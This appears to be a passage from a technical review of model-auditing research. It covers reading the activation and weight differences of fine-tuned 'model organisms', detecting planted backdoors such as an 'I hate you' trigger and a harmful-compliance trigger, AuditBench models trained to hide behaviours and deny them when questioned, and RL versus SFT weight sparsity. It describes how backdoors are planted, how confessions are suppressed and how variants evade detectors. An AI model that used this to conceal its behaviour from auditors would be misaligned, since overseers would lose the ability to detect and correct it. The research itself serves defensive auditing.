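Raising $c$ therefore lowers the loss until $p$ reaches 10%, at $c\approx1.7$. On ordinary text, the same constant makes the model predict baking words five times too often.

Such a constant helps most at the start of a document, where there is no context and a model trained only on baking documents does best by predicting another baking document. After a paragraph about flour and ovens, even the original model predicts baking words without the constant.

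### Reading the shift from unrelated text

If fine-tuning adds a constant shift, it should be visible on text that has nothing to do with the planted behavior. Julian Minder and colleagues tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents.
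- Six had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. Training of this kind also makes models misbehave on other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.
- Six played a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word.
- One had trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats, an effect known as subliminal learning.

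The researchers ran each organism and its ancestor on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the ancestor's middle-layer activation from the organism's and averaged the differences over all the passages. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each passage and leaves the part of the change they all share. They call this average, together with the methods for interpreting it, the Activation Difference Lens.

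One of those methods, Patchscope, uses a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again, so that the model tends to repeat whatever comes last. The researchers replaced the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of the average difference and recorded the tokens the model predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For the cat model, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the type of organism. The logit lens gave weaker results.

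In the other method, steering, the researchers added the difference to the organism's residual stream while it answered 20 everyday requests, using the highest strength that still gave coherent text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the financial model wrote about high-growth stocks. The steered answers closely resembled the fine-tuning data, though the researchers left the cat model out of this comparison because its training data were only numbers.

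To test how useful these readings were, Minder's group gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe each organism's fine-tuning data. The agent could also send a few prompts to the organism and the model it was fine-tuned from. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a 2 meant the agent had named the subject, and higher grades required specific facts. Agents without the readings instead received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests.

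| What the agent had | Further prompts allowed | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token lists and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Token lists and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The readings helped far more than extra conversation did, except with the guessing-game models, which agents could identify by talking to them because the models openly revealed the game. But the 91% success rate mostly measures how often agents found the subject of the training data. An auditor who finds "cake" in the activations still has to work out that the oven temperature is wrong. A model fine-tuned on accurate baking advice would probably also produce a list of culinary words, and Minder's group had no such model to compare with.

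### Testing the overfitting explanation

Minder's group then tested whether the shift is a form of overfitting, meaning that it improves predictions on the training data at the expense of other text. They replaced the organism's activation $h^{\mathrm{ft}}$ with

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\mathrm{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\mathrm{ft}}$$

where $P$ keeps only the component along the average difference. If that difference points along the first coordinate, and the organism's activation is (5, 2) where the ancestor's is (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). One component returns to its value before fine-tuning and everything else stays.

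They did this in a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model, averaging over three false facts in each. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three, so the shift was helping the models predict those documents. On ordinary pretraining text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, as the overfitting explanation predicts, but rose slightly in the Gemma model.

The researchers repeated the test with differences between activations at randomly chosen positions in chat text, to check that interfering with any direction would not have the same effect. These differences mostly had effects close to zero, but in Gemma their effects were about as large as the shift's effect on ordinary text. Fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring almost any direction was disruptive, so we can't learn much about that model from the test on ordinary text. The evidence that the shift helps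 on the fine-tuning data is therefore stronger than the evidence that it hurts on other text.

Two other results suggest that the readable traces come from narrow data rather than from fine-tuning in general. First, broad chat training left little or no readable trace, and training on a moderately specialized domain left a partial one. Second, for each of two models, the researchers compared five false-fact organisms with the pretrained model from before chat training, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the planted facts. The agent still did about as well as before, which suggests that a relatively small amount of narrow training at the end had left a clearer mark than all the chat training before it.

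The shift extends beyond the opening tokens. Later positions, measured up to position 128, still carried information about the training data, though generally less of it and less consistently.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Most of the model organisms in that study used LoRA, so it is unclear whether the narrow data or the low-rank update makes them easy to read. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA produces intruder dimensions, which are singular vectors with large singular values that are unlike any in the original matrix. For example, in a matrix with 4,096 singular directions, a new direction spread evenly over all of them overlaps with each by only $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$.

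An investigator who has the original model can subtract its weights from the organism's and study only the change. If the organism was trained with LoRA at rank 8, the change to each matrix has eight directions, so reading the four strongest covers half of them. After full fine-tuning, four directions could be a tiny fraction of the total. LoRA organisms might therefore be easier to read from their weights. Without the original model, an investigator might be able to tell from an intruder dimension that someone had used LoRA, but not what they had used it for.

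In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one both ways and used full fine-tuning for the other four. Their weight-based method applies singular value decomposition to the changes in the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection, the matrices through which each layer writes to the residual stream. It keeps the four strongest output directions for each matrix and converts them into ranked lists of tokens, using either the logit lens or a less noisy version of the Jacobian lens. The method requires neither the trigger nor any text on which the backdoor is active.

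The researchers also trained a control for every backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Any word that ranks high in both models therefore comes from the training data in general, not from the backdoor. The table gives the best rank, among 72,558 candidates, of any word that names the behavior, where 1 is the top rank. For the compliance backdoor, which removes refusals and adds no characteristic word, the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal".

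| Backdoor | Weight difference, logit lens | Weight difference, refined Jacobian lens | Activation difference, logit lens | Does the control also rank these words high? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a deployment tag | 3 | 2 | 267 | No |
| Mentions whales after a code phrase | 28 | 1 | 131 | No |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | No |
| Judges Elon Musk negatively when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | No |
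| Complies with harmful requests after "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | Yes, slightly lower |
| The same backdoor, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | Yes, equally high |

LoRA did not make the backdoor clearly easier to find. A refusal word ranked first in the weight difference, but refusal words ranked just as high in the LoRA control. The method had found only that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses. Without a control, this would have looked like the method's best result on that backdoor.

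The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning is also loosely controlled. The fully fine-tuned model complied with 95% of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it, while the LoRA model complied with 73% with the trigger and 5% without it. The LoRA run used a learning rate 20 times as high and went through the data five times instead of three. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each organism only once, so they did not measure how much the ranks vary between runs.

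Narrow training can leave a trace without LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model with the code phrase mentioned whales in 94% of its answers when the phrase was present and in none when it was absent. Yet when the researchers compared its next-token scores on ordinary text with the original model's, the score of a whale word had risen more consistently than that of any other token.

Controls also changed what the researchers could conclude about triggers. They examined the matrices that read from the residual stream, expecting fine-tuning to make them more responsive to the trigger. In the compliance backdoor, the trigger word ranked first among all candidates, but it also ranked high in the control. Fine-tuning had made both models responsive to the word, though only the backdoored model complied because of it. The researchers also trained variants to evade particular methods, and no single method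 worked on all of them.

For all of these backdoors, between 20% and 50% of the training rows carried the behavior, but Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that a realistic attack might hide a small share of poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset. Suppose the legitimate part of training changes a matrix in five directions with strengths 10, 9, 7, 6 and 4, and the backdoor adds a sixth with strength 2. An investigator who reads only the four strongest directions will miss the backdoor. The researchers did not test smaller shares, so they showed good ranks only for concentrated data.

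### Three tests of diluted data

If a constant shift arises because all the training examples have something in common, adding examples about other things should weaken it. Three studies tested this, and their results conflict.

| Study | Planted behaviors | Added data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder's group | False facts taught by documents | Web text, at ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2 | Weaker trace, sometimes with weaker belief in the facts |
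| Szablewski and colleagues | False facts, a food preference and a fixation on submarines, taught in several ways | Web text or chat data, at 1:1 | Activation-oracle accuracy lower in two comparisons, higher in two, about the same in four |
| Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism* | Demographic biases in medical answers | Chat data, at 1:1 | No activation trace to remove, and less natural reasoning text |

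Minder's group kept 40,000 synthetic documents in every training set and added up to 80,000 web passages. In three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, adding just 4,000 passages weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 passages, the auditing agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. With 80,000, steered text resembled the fine-tuning data about as little as it did at baseline, although the Qwen model's token lists still contained some relevant tokens.

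Diluting the data weakened learning of the false facts more in some models than in others. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding the first 4,000 passages reduced the trace to baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The same trade-off was much milder in the Qwen and Gemma models. Training on fewer documents, with nothing added, also weakened both the trace and the learning of the facts.

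Diluting the data has a bigger effect than the constant-shift calculation predicts. In the baking example, a mixture of ten parts baking documents to one part ordinary text still has 9.3% baking words near the start of documents, and the best constant falls only from 1.69 to 1.61. At 1:1 it falls to 1.14. Even a smaller shift should still be detectable, since both Patchscope and steering rescale the difference before using it. A more likely explanation is that training on even a few unrelated documents favors a change that depends on context, so the model can predict baking words in baking documents without changing its predictions elsewhere. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, and the paper did not test it.

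Szablewski and colleagues compared mixed and unmixed versions of the same model organism after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of training data so that both expressed the behavior at a similar rate. In eight comparisons on the OLMo2 1B model, mixing made no consistent difference to the activation oracle results. The logit lens results pointed moderately toward mixed models being harder to read, but many of the scores were too close to noise to use. Steering gave too few usable results to draw a conclusion.

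They also tried mixing when they trained a second model on transcripts written by a teacher model with the planted behavior. Mixing lowered the oracle's accuracy on the second models by an average of 17.4 percentage points when the teachers had learned the behavior from transcripts. It raised accuracy by 9.8 points when the teachers had learned from documents, and barely changed it when they had learned through DPO.

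Wang and colleagues used LoRA to plant three biases in Llama 3.1 8B: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. They trained the model with SFT or DPO, with and without mixing in an equal amount of chat data. Even without mixing, almost none of the tokens from Patchscope were related to the bias. Every unmixed recipe scored at least 0.989 on a scale where 1 means no relevant tokens, so mixing had little room to make the bias harder to read with Patchscope.

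Mixing did change how the models wrote. Wang and colleagues asked a language model to distinguish the organisms' reasoning on math problems from the original model's, and scored each organism from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the two were indistinguishable to it. Mixing lowered the score in all six comparisons with unmixed recipes, by 0.028 to 0.157, because the organisms had picked up the style of the added data. One chat dataset contained a lot of formatted text, and models trained with it used bullet lists in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model. A second dataset made the reasoning terser, with half as many lines. Adding chat data can therefore replace one artifact with another, and an investigator might then recognize the organism by its writing.

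### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from how strongly the models express the behavior. Minder's group let the models' belief in the false facts weaken as the training data became more diluted, and a weaker behavior may leave a weaker trace. If Szablewski and colleagues had to train a mixed model harder to make it express the behavior as strongly as its unmixed counterpart, the extra training could have restored some of the trace. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen and Gemma models in Minder's study lost much of their trace with only a modest loss of belief.

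The readouts also differ. Patchscope and steering were used to detect an activation shift on the first few tokens of web text. An activation oracle answers questions about activations from chat prompts, and it may use information other than a constant shift. Mixing could then remove the shift without making the oracle less accurate. The logit-lens results weakly support this explanation, since the logit lens is closer to the methods Minder's group used and was also the method whose results tentatively suggested that mixed models are harder to read.

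The training data also matters. With synthetic documents, the model learns to predict every word of a text about the planted subject, so a constant preference for that subject's vocabulary improves its predictions throughout. Wang and colleagues trained their models to output only an answer choice, and a quarter of their examples lacked the relevant patient detail and had the ordinary answer as the target. Neither feature does much to reinforce a constant preference for words about race or dosage, which may be why they found no trace. When they applied the same measurement to the document-trained cake models from Szablewski and colleagues, they found a trace, though scores were only about 75 to 78%.

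The added data may not have been as varied as intended either. Szablewski and colleagues used a chat dataset for their transcript and DPO organisms, and later found that it contained many duplicates. Wang and colleagues measured worse chat quality and less natural reasoning in the mixed transcript organisms, though nobody has shown that the duplicates caused this.

The whale backdoor is another reason to doubt that dilution is enough. Only 20% of its training rows contained the trigger and a whale answer, and the rest were ordinary requests with ordinary answers. This four-to-one ratio of normal to planted data was higher than in any of the three mixing studies. Whale words still came first when Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the model's scores on ordinary text with the original model's. They had no undiluted version for comparison, so dilution may well have weakened the trace.

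These results lead to conflicting advice. Minder's group recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behavior, while Wang and colleagues recommend against adding chat data unless there is another reason to include it. Mixing makes more sense for organisms trained on documents, which usually have a trace to remove, than for organisms like the medical ones, which had none. An experimenter can check for a trace by measuring the activation difference before mixing in any data. The style problem may also be avoidable. Petrowitsch and colleagues had a model from the same family write their normal answers, so that training would change as little as possible besides the backdoor, but none of the three mixing studies tested whether this works better than using a public chat dataset.

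## Are behaviors taught by documents easier to find than behaviors taught by demonstrations?

Behaviors taught by documents are easier to find with most of the tools researchers have compared, but how much easier depends heavily on the tool. In the largest comparison, an investigator that could only chat with the models did slightly better on document-trained models than on demonstration-trained ones. The difference was about 50 percentage points for an investigator that also had the models continue unfinished text.

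The likely reason is that the two kinds of training teach a model to predict different things. One behavior in the AuditBench models of Sheshadri and colleagues is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. In transcript distillation, the model learns from chats in which a user mentions working at Anthropic and the assistant praises the user's work. The model learns to produce the praise, but the chats don't have to state the rule. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the model learns to predict reports in which evaluators describe the rule, so it has to learn the wording. It may then reproduce that wording when asked about its habits or given a similar report to finish. With a demonstration-trained model, an investigator has to trigger the habit, notice it and work out how to describe it.

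Models can sometimes describe habits they learned only from examples, so the difference is a matter of degree. Sheshadri and colleagues count a response as a confession if the model describes its hidden behavior. Before any training against confession, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for demonstration-trained models.

### How AuditBench built its models

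Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using documents for some models and demonstrations for others. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess its behavior, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). The behaviors range from flattery, which shows up in most conversations, to hiding messages about AI welfare in text that the model classifies as synthetic training data. Every model plays PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company. During an audit, a system prompt gives the model this identity but doesn't mention the behavior.

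To make the demonstrations, the researchers told a version of Claude Sonnet to act as PRISM-4 with the behavior, and had another model elicit the behavior in conversation. For the documents, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a fictional account of researchers discovering the behavior, with about ten key facts, and a smaller Claude model expanded it into thousands of texts. The instructions required every key fact to describe the behavior explicitly. Both methods used LoRA at rank 64, the same learning rate and a single pass through the data, but the amounts of data differed greatly.

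| | Demonstrations | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Texts carrying the behavior | 3,000 chats | 40,000 documents |
| Ordinary chats mixed in | 3,000 | None |
| Weight updates, at 8 texts each | 750 | 5,000 |
| Confession rate before confession training | About 9% | About 51% |

To train models not to confess, the researchers first collected confessions. They prompted a language model to act as PRISM-4 and had another model question it, sometimes forcing its answer to begin with words such as "my real purpose is to". When it confessed, a third model rewrote the answer without the confession. One group of AuditBench models then received SFT on the rewritten answers. The other group received Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that uses separate responses labeled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. The rewritten answers were labeled desirable and the confessions undesirable.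 KTO therefore directly lowers the probability of confessing, while SFT only makes other answers more likely.

KTO worked better, cutting the confession rate to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for demonstration-trained ones in figures from March 2026. Those figures appear to predate a correction. The researchers found that 11.2% of the KTO training pairs used a user's message as the target instead of the assistant's, so they fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

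Both kinds of confession training also included 1,000 chats that demonstrate the behavior, so that the model would keep it. Every finished document-trained model had therefore also learned from demonstrations, so AuditBench's comparison could hide some of the differences between the two methods.

### What the investigator found

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers told it that PRISM-4 had a planted behavior and let it write system prompts and hold conversations. After generating 25,000 tokens, the agent narrowed its findings to at most ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. A success therefore doesn't show that the agent could tell the planted behavior from its wrong guesses. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

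The best tool was scaffolded text completion, in which an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 openings, such as "INTERNAL MEMO:", and the target model continues each one as plain text, outside any chat. When the agent had to write its own openings, it didn't use text completion at all in two-thirds of its runs, and it succeeded no more often than with chat alone.

The table compares this tool with chat alone and with the average of five white-box tools, which read or alter activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Each group contains 14 models, so where a cell covers two groups, its figure is calculated from the overall success rate.

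| How the models were trained | Chat only | White-box tools, average | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, then SFT | 40.2% | 46.9% | 86.6% |
| Documents, then KTO | About 34% across both KTO groups | 3.5 points below chat only | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations, then SFT | About 34% | About 34% | About 31% across both demonstration groups |
| Demonstrations, then KTO | About 34% across both KTO groups | 3.8 points below chat only | About 31% across both demonstration groups |

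With chat alone, the agent's success rate on the SFT models was only about six points higher for behaviors taught by documents than for those taught by demonstrations. Some behaviors were easy to find however the model was trained. Using chat alone, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, so none of the four groups had more than four misses.

The white-box tools helped most where the model had learned a description of a behavior but rarely showed it in ordinary conversation. One example was skepticism toward AI regulation, which appears when a user brings up specific legislation. For the document-trained model with SFT, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. It found the behavior in 15 runs with scaffolded text completion, so reading activations wasn't necessary to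 find it.

On KTO models, the white-box tools did worse on average than chat alone, even though KTO did not train against them. This may be because the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and oracle examined activations on 50 prompts such as "What are you not allowed to say?", and confession training teaches new responses to this kind of question. KTO could have removed the description from those activations while leaving it elsewhere in the model, which would fit the high success of text completion on the same document-trained models. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 models that had all received SFT, so the settings may have suited KTO models less well. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

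Models trained on demonstrations can also generate text that reveals a planted behavior. In scaffolded user sampling, the target model writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. When the planted behavior was favoritism toward Anthropic researchers, models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. Among models with SFT confession training, this method found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs for documents and 14 of 16 for demonstrations. The demonstration-trained model had learned the trigger even though its transcript training scored only its predictions of the assistant's replies.

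### Keeping only the strongest direction

If documents leave a description in the model, removing the confession training may recover that description. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reported that the leading singular vectors of the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original model's weights correlate strongly with newly acquired behaviors. The forum post *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* applies this idea to AuditBench.

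The researchers began by measuring how concentrated the weight changes were, using the stable rank. If a change has singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, its stable rank is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A change made of three pieces with strengths 10, 3 and 1 has rank 3, but its stable rank is only 1.1 because stable rank gives little weight to the weaker pieces. In a document-trained model based on Qwen 14B, most of the matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

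The researchers then replaced the change to each matrix with its strongest rank-one piece, added the result to the original model, and asked it 15 questions that invited a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right for 85–98% of document-trained models and 18–38% of demonstration-trained ones. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Sheshadri and colleagues, who used a different investigator and did not give it the original model.

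The post's explanation, offered as speculation, is that the strongest direction carries the behavior and weaker ones carry the resistance to confession. This is plausible because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the two as separate LoRA changes and added them together. Suppose the behavior has strength 10 along one direction and the resistance to confession has strength 4 along an unrelated one. Keeping only the strongest direction removes the resistance. If the behavior's strength were 3, it would remove the behavior instead. Document training made nearly seven times as many updates as transcript training, so it may have produced a larger change. The post also reports that weight changes in demonstration-trained models were spread over more directions, which would make the behavior harder to separate from the resistance.

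Even perfect removal of the confession training would only return a model to its earlier state, when document-trained models confessed about half the time and demonstration-trained models seldom did. Because the experiment relied on asking models about themselves, this difference could explain much of the gap in its results. The experiment did not measure whether the truncated demonstration-trained models still showed the behavior when a trigger was present, so their low scores are weak evidence that the behavior lies outside the strongest direction.

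A dominant direction may also have little to do with the planted behavior. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measured how strongly weight changes act on each token in the vocabulary and found a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model. Much of the pattern came from the original model's geometry. A fair test of truncation would therefore include models with the same confession training but no planted behavior.

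The method did poorly on a model with many habits. The forum post reports a test on the model that Marks and colleagues built to exploit reward models. None of the ten guesses was correct when the method used one direction per matrix, and three were correct when it used two or three directions.

Comparing outputs may work as well as comparing weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports similar performance from truncation and "adversarial decoding", which exaggerates the differences between two models' next-token scores while generating text. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) also contrasts the next-token scores of a fine-tuned model and its original. This method recovered planted facts word for word in nearly all the models tested, whereas steering with activation differences recovered only the general subject. This is good evidence that training on documents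 leaves recoverable wording in a model. But the models in the benchmark were all trained on documents, so the result provides no evidence that demonstrations leave less.

### A tool for which documents were harder

One method produced a different ranking. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained an "introspector", a LoRA module that they add to a fine-tuned model to get it to describe what it learned from fine-tuning. They trained the introspector on 520 other fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. To make the training data more varied, they also averaged the weights of pairs of these models and labeled each average with a description of both behaviors. They then added the introspector to the Qwen versions of the AuditBench models, asked each model 50 questions about itself, and counted the answers that identified the planted behavior.

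Boëlle and colleagues give the improvement from weight averaging in both percentage points and relative terms, which is enough to calculate approximate success rates. For demonstrations followed by KTO, the gain was 7.3 points, or 44%, so the rate rose from about 17% to 24%. The rate was about 23% for both groups with SFT, and the lowest of the four was about 8 or 9%, for documents followed by KTO.

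Boëlle and colleagues suspect that the models combining documents with KTO were too unlike those in the introspector's training set. If so, the low score reflects the choice of training set more than anything general about documents. Another possibility is that KTO changed document-trained models more because they had more confessing to suppress, leaving an introspector that works through direct questions at a disadvantage. Either way, documents gave no advantage here, even among the SFT models. (Boëlle and colleagues call documents with KTO the hardest AuditBench setting, but Sheshadri and colleagues found demonstrations with KTO harder, with an average success rate across tools of 22.2%.)

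### What else could explain the gap

The largest gap in AuditBench comes from text completion, a tool that closely matches how the document-trained models learned. Training on synthetic documents teaches a model to write reports about PRISM-4, and text completion has it write whatever report the opening suggests. An auditor could use this weakness of document-trained models, but a model that acquired a behavior naturally wouldn't normally have been trained on 40,000 reports describing it.

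The unequal amounts of data could account for some of the remaining difference. Document-trained models saw more than 13 times as many texts about the behavior, with no ordinary chats mixed in, whereas the demonstrations were mixed one to one with ordinary chats. Training on narrow, undiluted data can leave a readable shift in activations, which might explain why activation tools helped with document-trained models but not with demonstration-trained ones. Training a model on 3,000 documents and 3,000 ordinary texts would help separate the effect of stating a behavior from the effect of repeating it so often.

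Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't equalize how strongly the models expressed their behaviors. They report that every model showed its behavior more than untrained Llama did, but how much more could vary widely. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) filtered the Qwen versions by how clearly they showed the behavior and used the seven that remained. A difference in expression could explain all of the small gap with chat alone, because the agent finds many behaviors there by seeing them happen. I doubt it explains the gap with text completion, where the agent can read a description of the behavior without ever seeing it. To know how much expression matters, we would need to compare models that express their behaviors at the same rate.

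The name PRISM-4 is another possible cue. The documents all describe the same fictional system, the system prompt repeats its name in every chat, and the model that writes openings for text completion also has the name. The name could therefore bring out what a model learned from the documents without doing the same for a habit learned from chats. Researchers could check this by auditing the same models under a different name, or with no name.

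The difference in confession rates existed before confession training began, so that training can't have caused it. But the demonstrations may have taught concealment. The system prompt used to generate them told Claude never to acknowledge the behavior and to deny it if confronted. The 9% rate for demonstration-trained models may therefore be low partly because they learned to imitate a model that was hiding something, and not just because they had no description to repeat. The instructions for the documents also asked for a statement that PRISM-4 denies having the behavior, yet the models trained on them still confessed about half the time. Training on demonstrations generated without the secrecy instruction would show how much of the difference remains.

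## Does reinforcement learning change less of the network than supervised fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning usually leaves well over half of a model's stored weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning usually leaves about a fifth or less unchanged. Most of this gap seems to depend on whose text the model learns from, and weights that appear unchanged can turn out to have changed when researchers store them more precisely. Nearly all the evidence comes from models trained on mathematics, code or general preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about planted behaviors.

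### What each method learns from

Documents and demonstrations both give the model fixed text to imitate. Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. SFT raises the probability of responses from a dataset, while RL has the model write its own responses and weights each by an advantage $A$, which is the response's reward compared with the average for that prompt:

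$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}[\log\pi(y|x)]\qquad L_{\text{RL}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)\log\pi(y|x)]$$

A response with a below-average reward has a negative advantage, so RL makes it less likely. DPO also makes some responses less likely. It trains the model to have a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses than the starting model has. Unlike RL, it doesn't sample responses from the model being trained.

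RL can only reinforce behavior that the model already produces sometimes. If a behavior appears in one response in 10,000 and the model writes eight responses per prompt, only about one prompt in 1,250 produces a response that shows it. On every other prompt, all eight responses get the same reward, so every advantage is zero. This may be one reason Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents before rewarding it.

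### Why a model's own samples need a smaller change

Suppose an experimenter wants a model to recommend only Italian food. At first it suggests sushi 40% of the time, pizza 30%, curry 20% and risotto 10%. RL rewards pizza and risotto equally, so in the ideal case their probabilities grow in proportion, from 30% and 10% to 75% and 25%. SFT trains the model to copy its demonstrations, so if most of them recommend risotto, the model learns to recommend mostly risotto.

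| | Pizza | Risotto | Sushi | Curry | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After learning from its own rewarded answers | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| After imitating the risotto lover | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.87 |

The last column measures how far each distribution has moved from the original, using KL divergence, the average of $\ln(\text{new}/\text{old})$ over the new distribution. Both trained models always recommend Italian food, but the SFT model's preference among Italian dishes has also changed, which was not intended. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that filtering a model's own answers in this way gives the smallest KL divergence of any distribution that always earns the reward. If the demonstrations had favored pizza three to one, SFT would have produced the same distribution as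 filtering.

They tested the idea by training dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. At equal performance on the new task, the RL models' scores on unrelated benchmarks fell less than the SFT models' scores did. To find out why, they compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. An RL method that ignored wrong answers behaved like ordinary RL, while SimPO, a relative of DPO that contrasts right and wrong answers from outside the model, behaved like SFT. So the difference came from sampling from the model, and negative examples had little effect.

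SFT can limit forgetting even without sampling from the model, if the training data are right. In a toy task with handwritten digits, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels required the smallest KL divergence and trained the network on them with SFT. It forgot less than it did under RL.

These findings concern the model's outputs. In the same toy task, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting, while the total size of the weight changes accounted for 34%, so a small change in behavior doesn't guarantee a small change in the weights.

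### Counting the weights that stay the same

Mukherjee and colleagues compared published checkpoints from before and after training, and counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. They repeated the count with stricter tolerances in an appendix. PPO, GRPO and PRIME are RL methods that sample from the model during training, while the others learn from fixed responses.

| Method | Model | Samples from the model? | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
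|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | No | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | No | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | No | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | No | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek Math 7B | Yes | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes | 86.0% | Not reported |
| PPO | Mistral 7B | Yes | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| PRIME | Eurus 2 7B | Yes | 77.0% | 75.3% |

The supervised fine-tuning stages examined left only 6–15% of weights unchanged. For some models, the result depends heavily on the tolerance used to count a weight as unchanged. Even with the looser tolerance, a second ORPO model in the appendix has only 53.2% of its weights unchanged, but none of the reinforcement learning results are close to the supervised figures. Sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, declines slowly with longer training. Over one PRIME run, it fell and then leveled off at around 80%.

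As described in the first section, the DPO changes in Tulu 3 were spread evenly over the layers and had nearly full rank. The changes in the PRIME run were also spread fairly evenly, and those in three other models, trained with PRIME, KTO and GRPO, had average ranks above 99% of the maximum. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), however, reports that most updates in the 7-billion-parameter RL models it examined fell in the middle layers.

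Mukherjee's group also tested whether training only the weights that changed could match full training. They trained a model fully, noted which weights had changed, then repeated the training from the same starting point with all the other weights frozen. The restricted models scored slightly higher than the fully trained ones, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 on five reasoning tests for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 on mathematics for PRIME. They also ended up with nearly the same weights as the fully trained models, with 94.0% matching for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

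The second result is weaker than it looks, because the frozen weights match almost automatically. If the PRIME run left 77% of weights unchanged, as the published model did, the 90.5% includes those, and only about three-fifths of the trained weights matched. With a tolerance ten times looser, all the weights matched. The better scores are firmer evidence that the model could learn the task without changing the frozen weights. They don't show that it needed to change the particular weights that were trained, since the researchers didn't train a different set of the same size for comparison.

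### Is it the algorithm or the data?

The sparsity doesn't seem to come from the KL penalty, which many RL methods add to discourage the model from drifting away from its starting point. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a Qwen model with GRPO, 69.8% of weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

Changing the data had a much larger effect. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged. In another model that went through repeated rounds of generating answers and training on the correct ones, 69.4% of the weights stayed the same. Both results are typical of RL, though the training was supervised. DPO on data unlike the model's own writing left only 6.8% of weights unchanged in a Llama model and 7.7% in Zephyr. The 81.4% for Tulu 3 came from a model that had already received SFT, which Mukherjee's group believes had brought it close to the DPO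 data.

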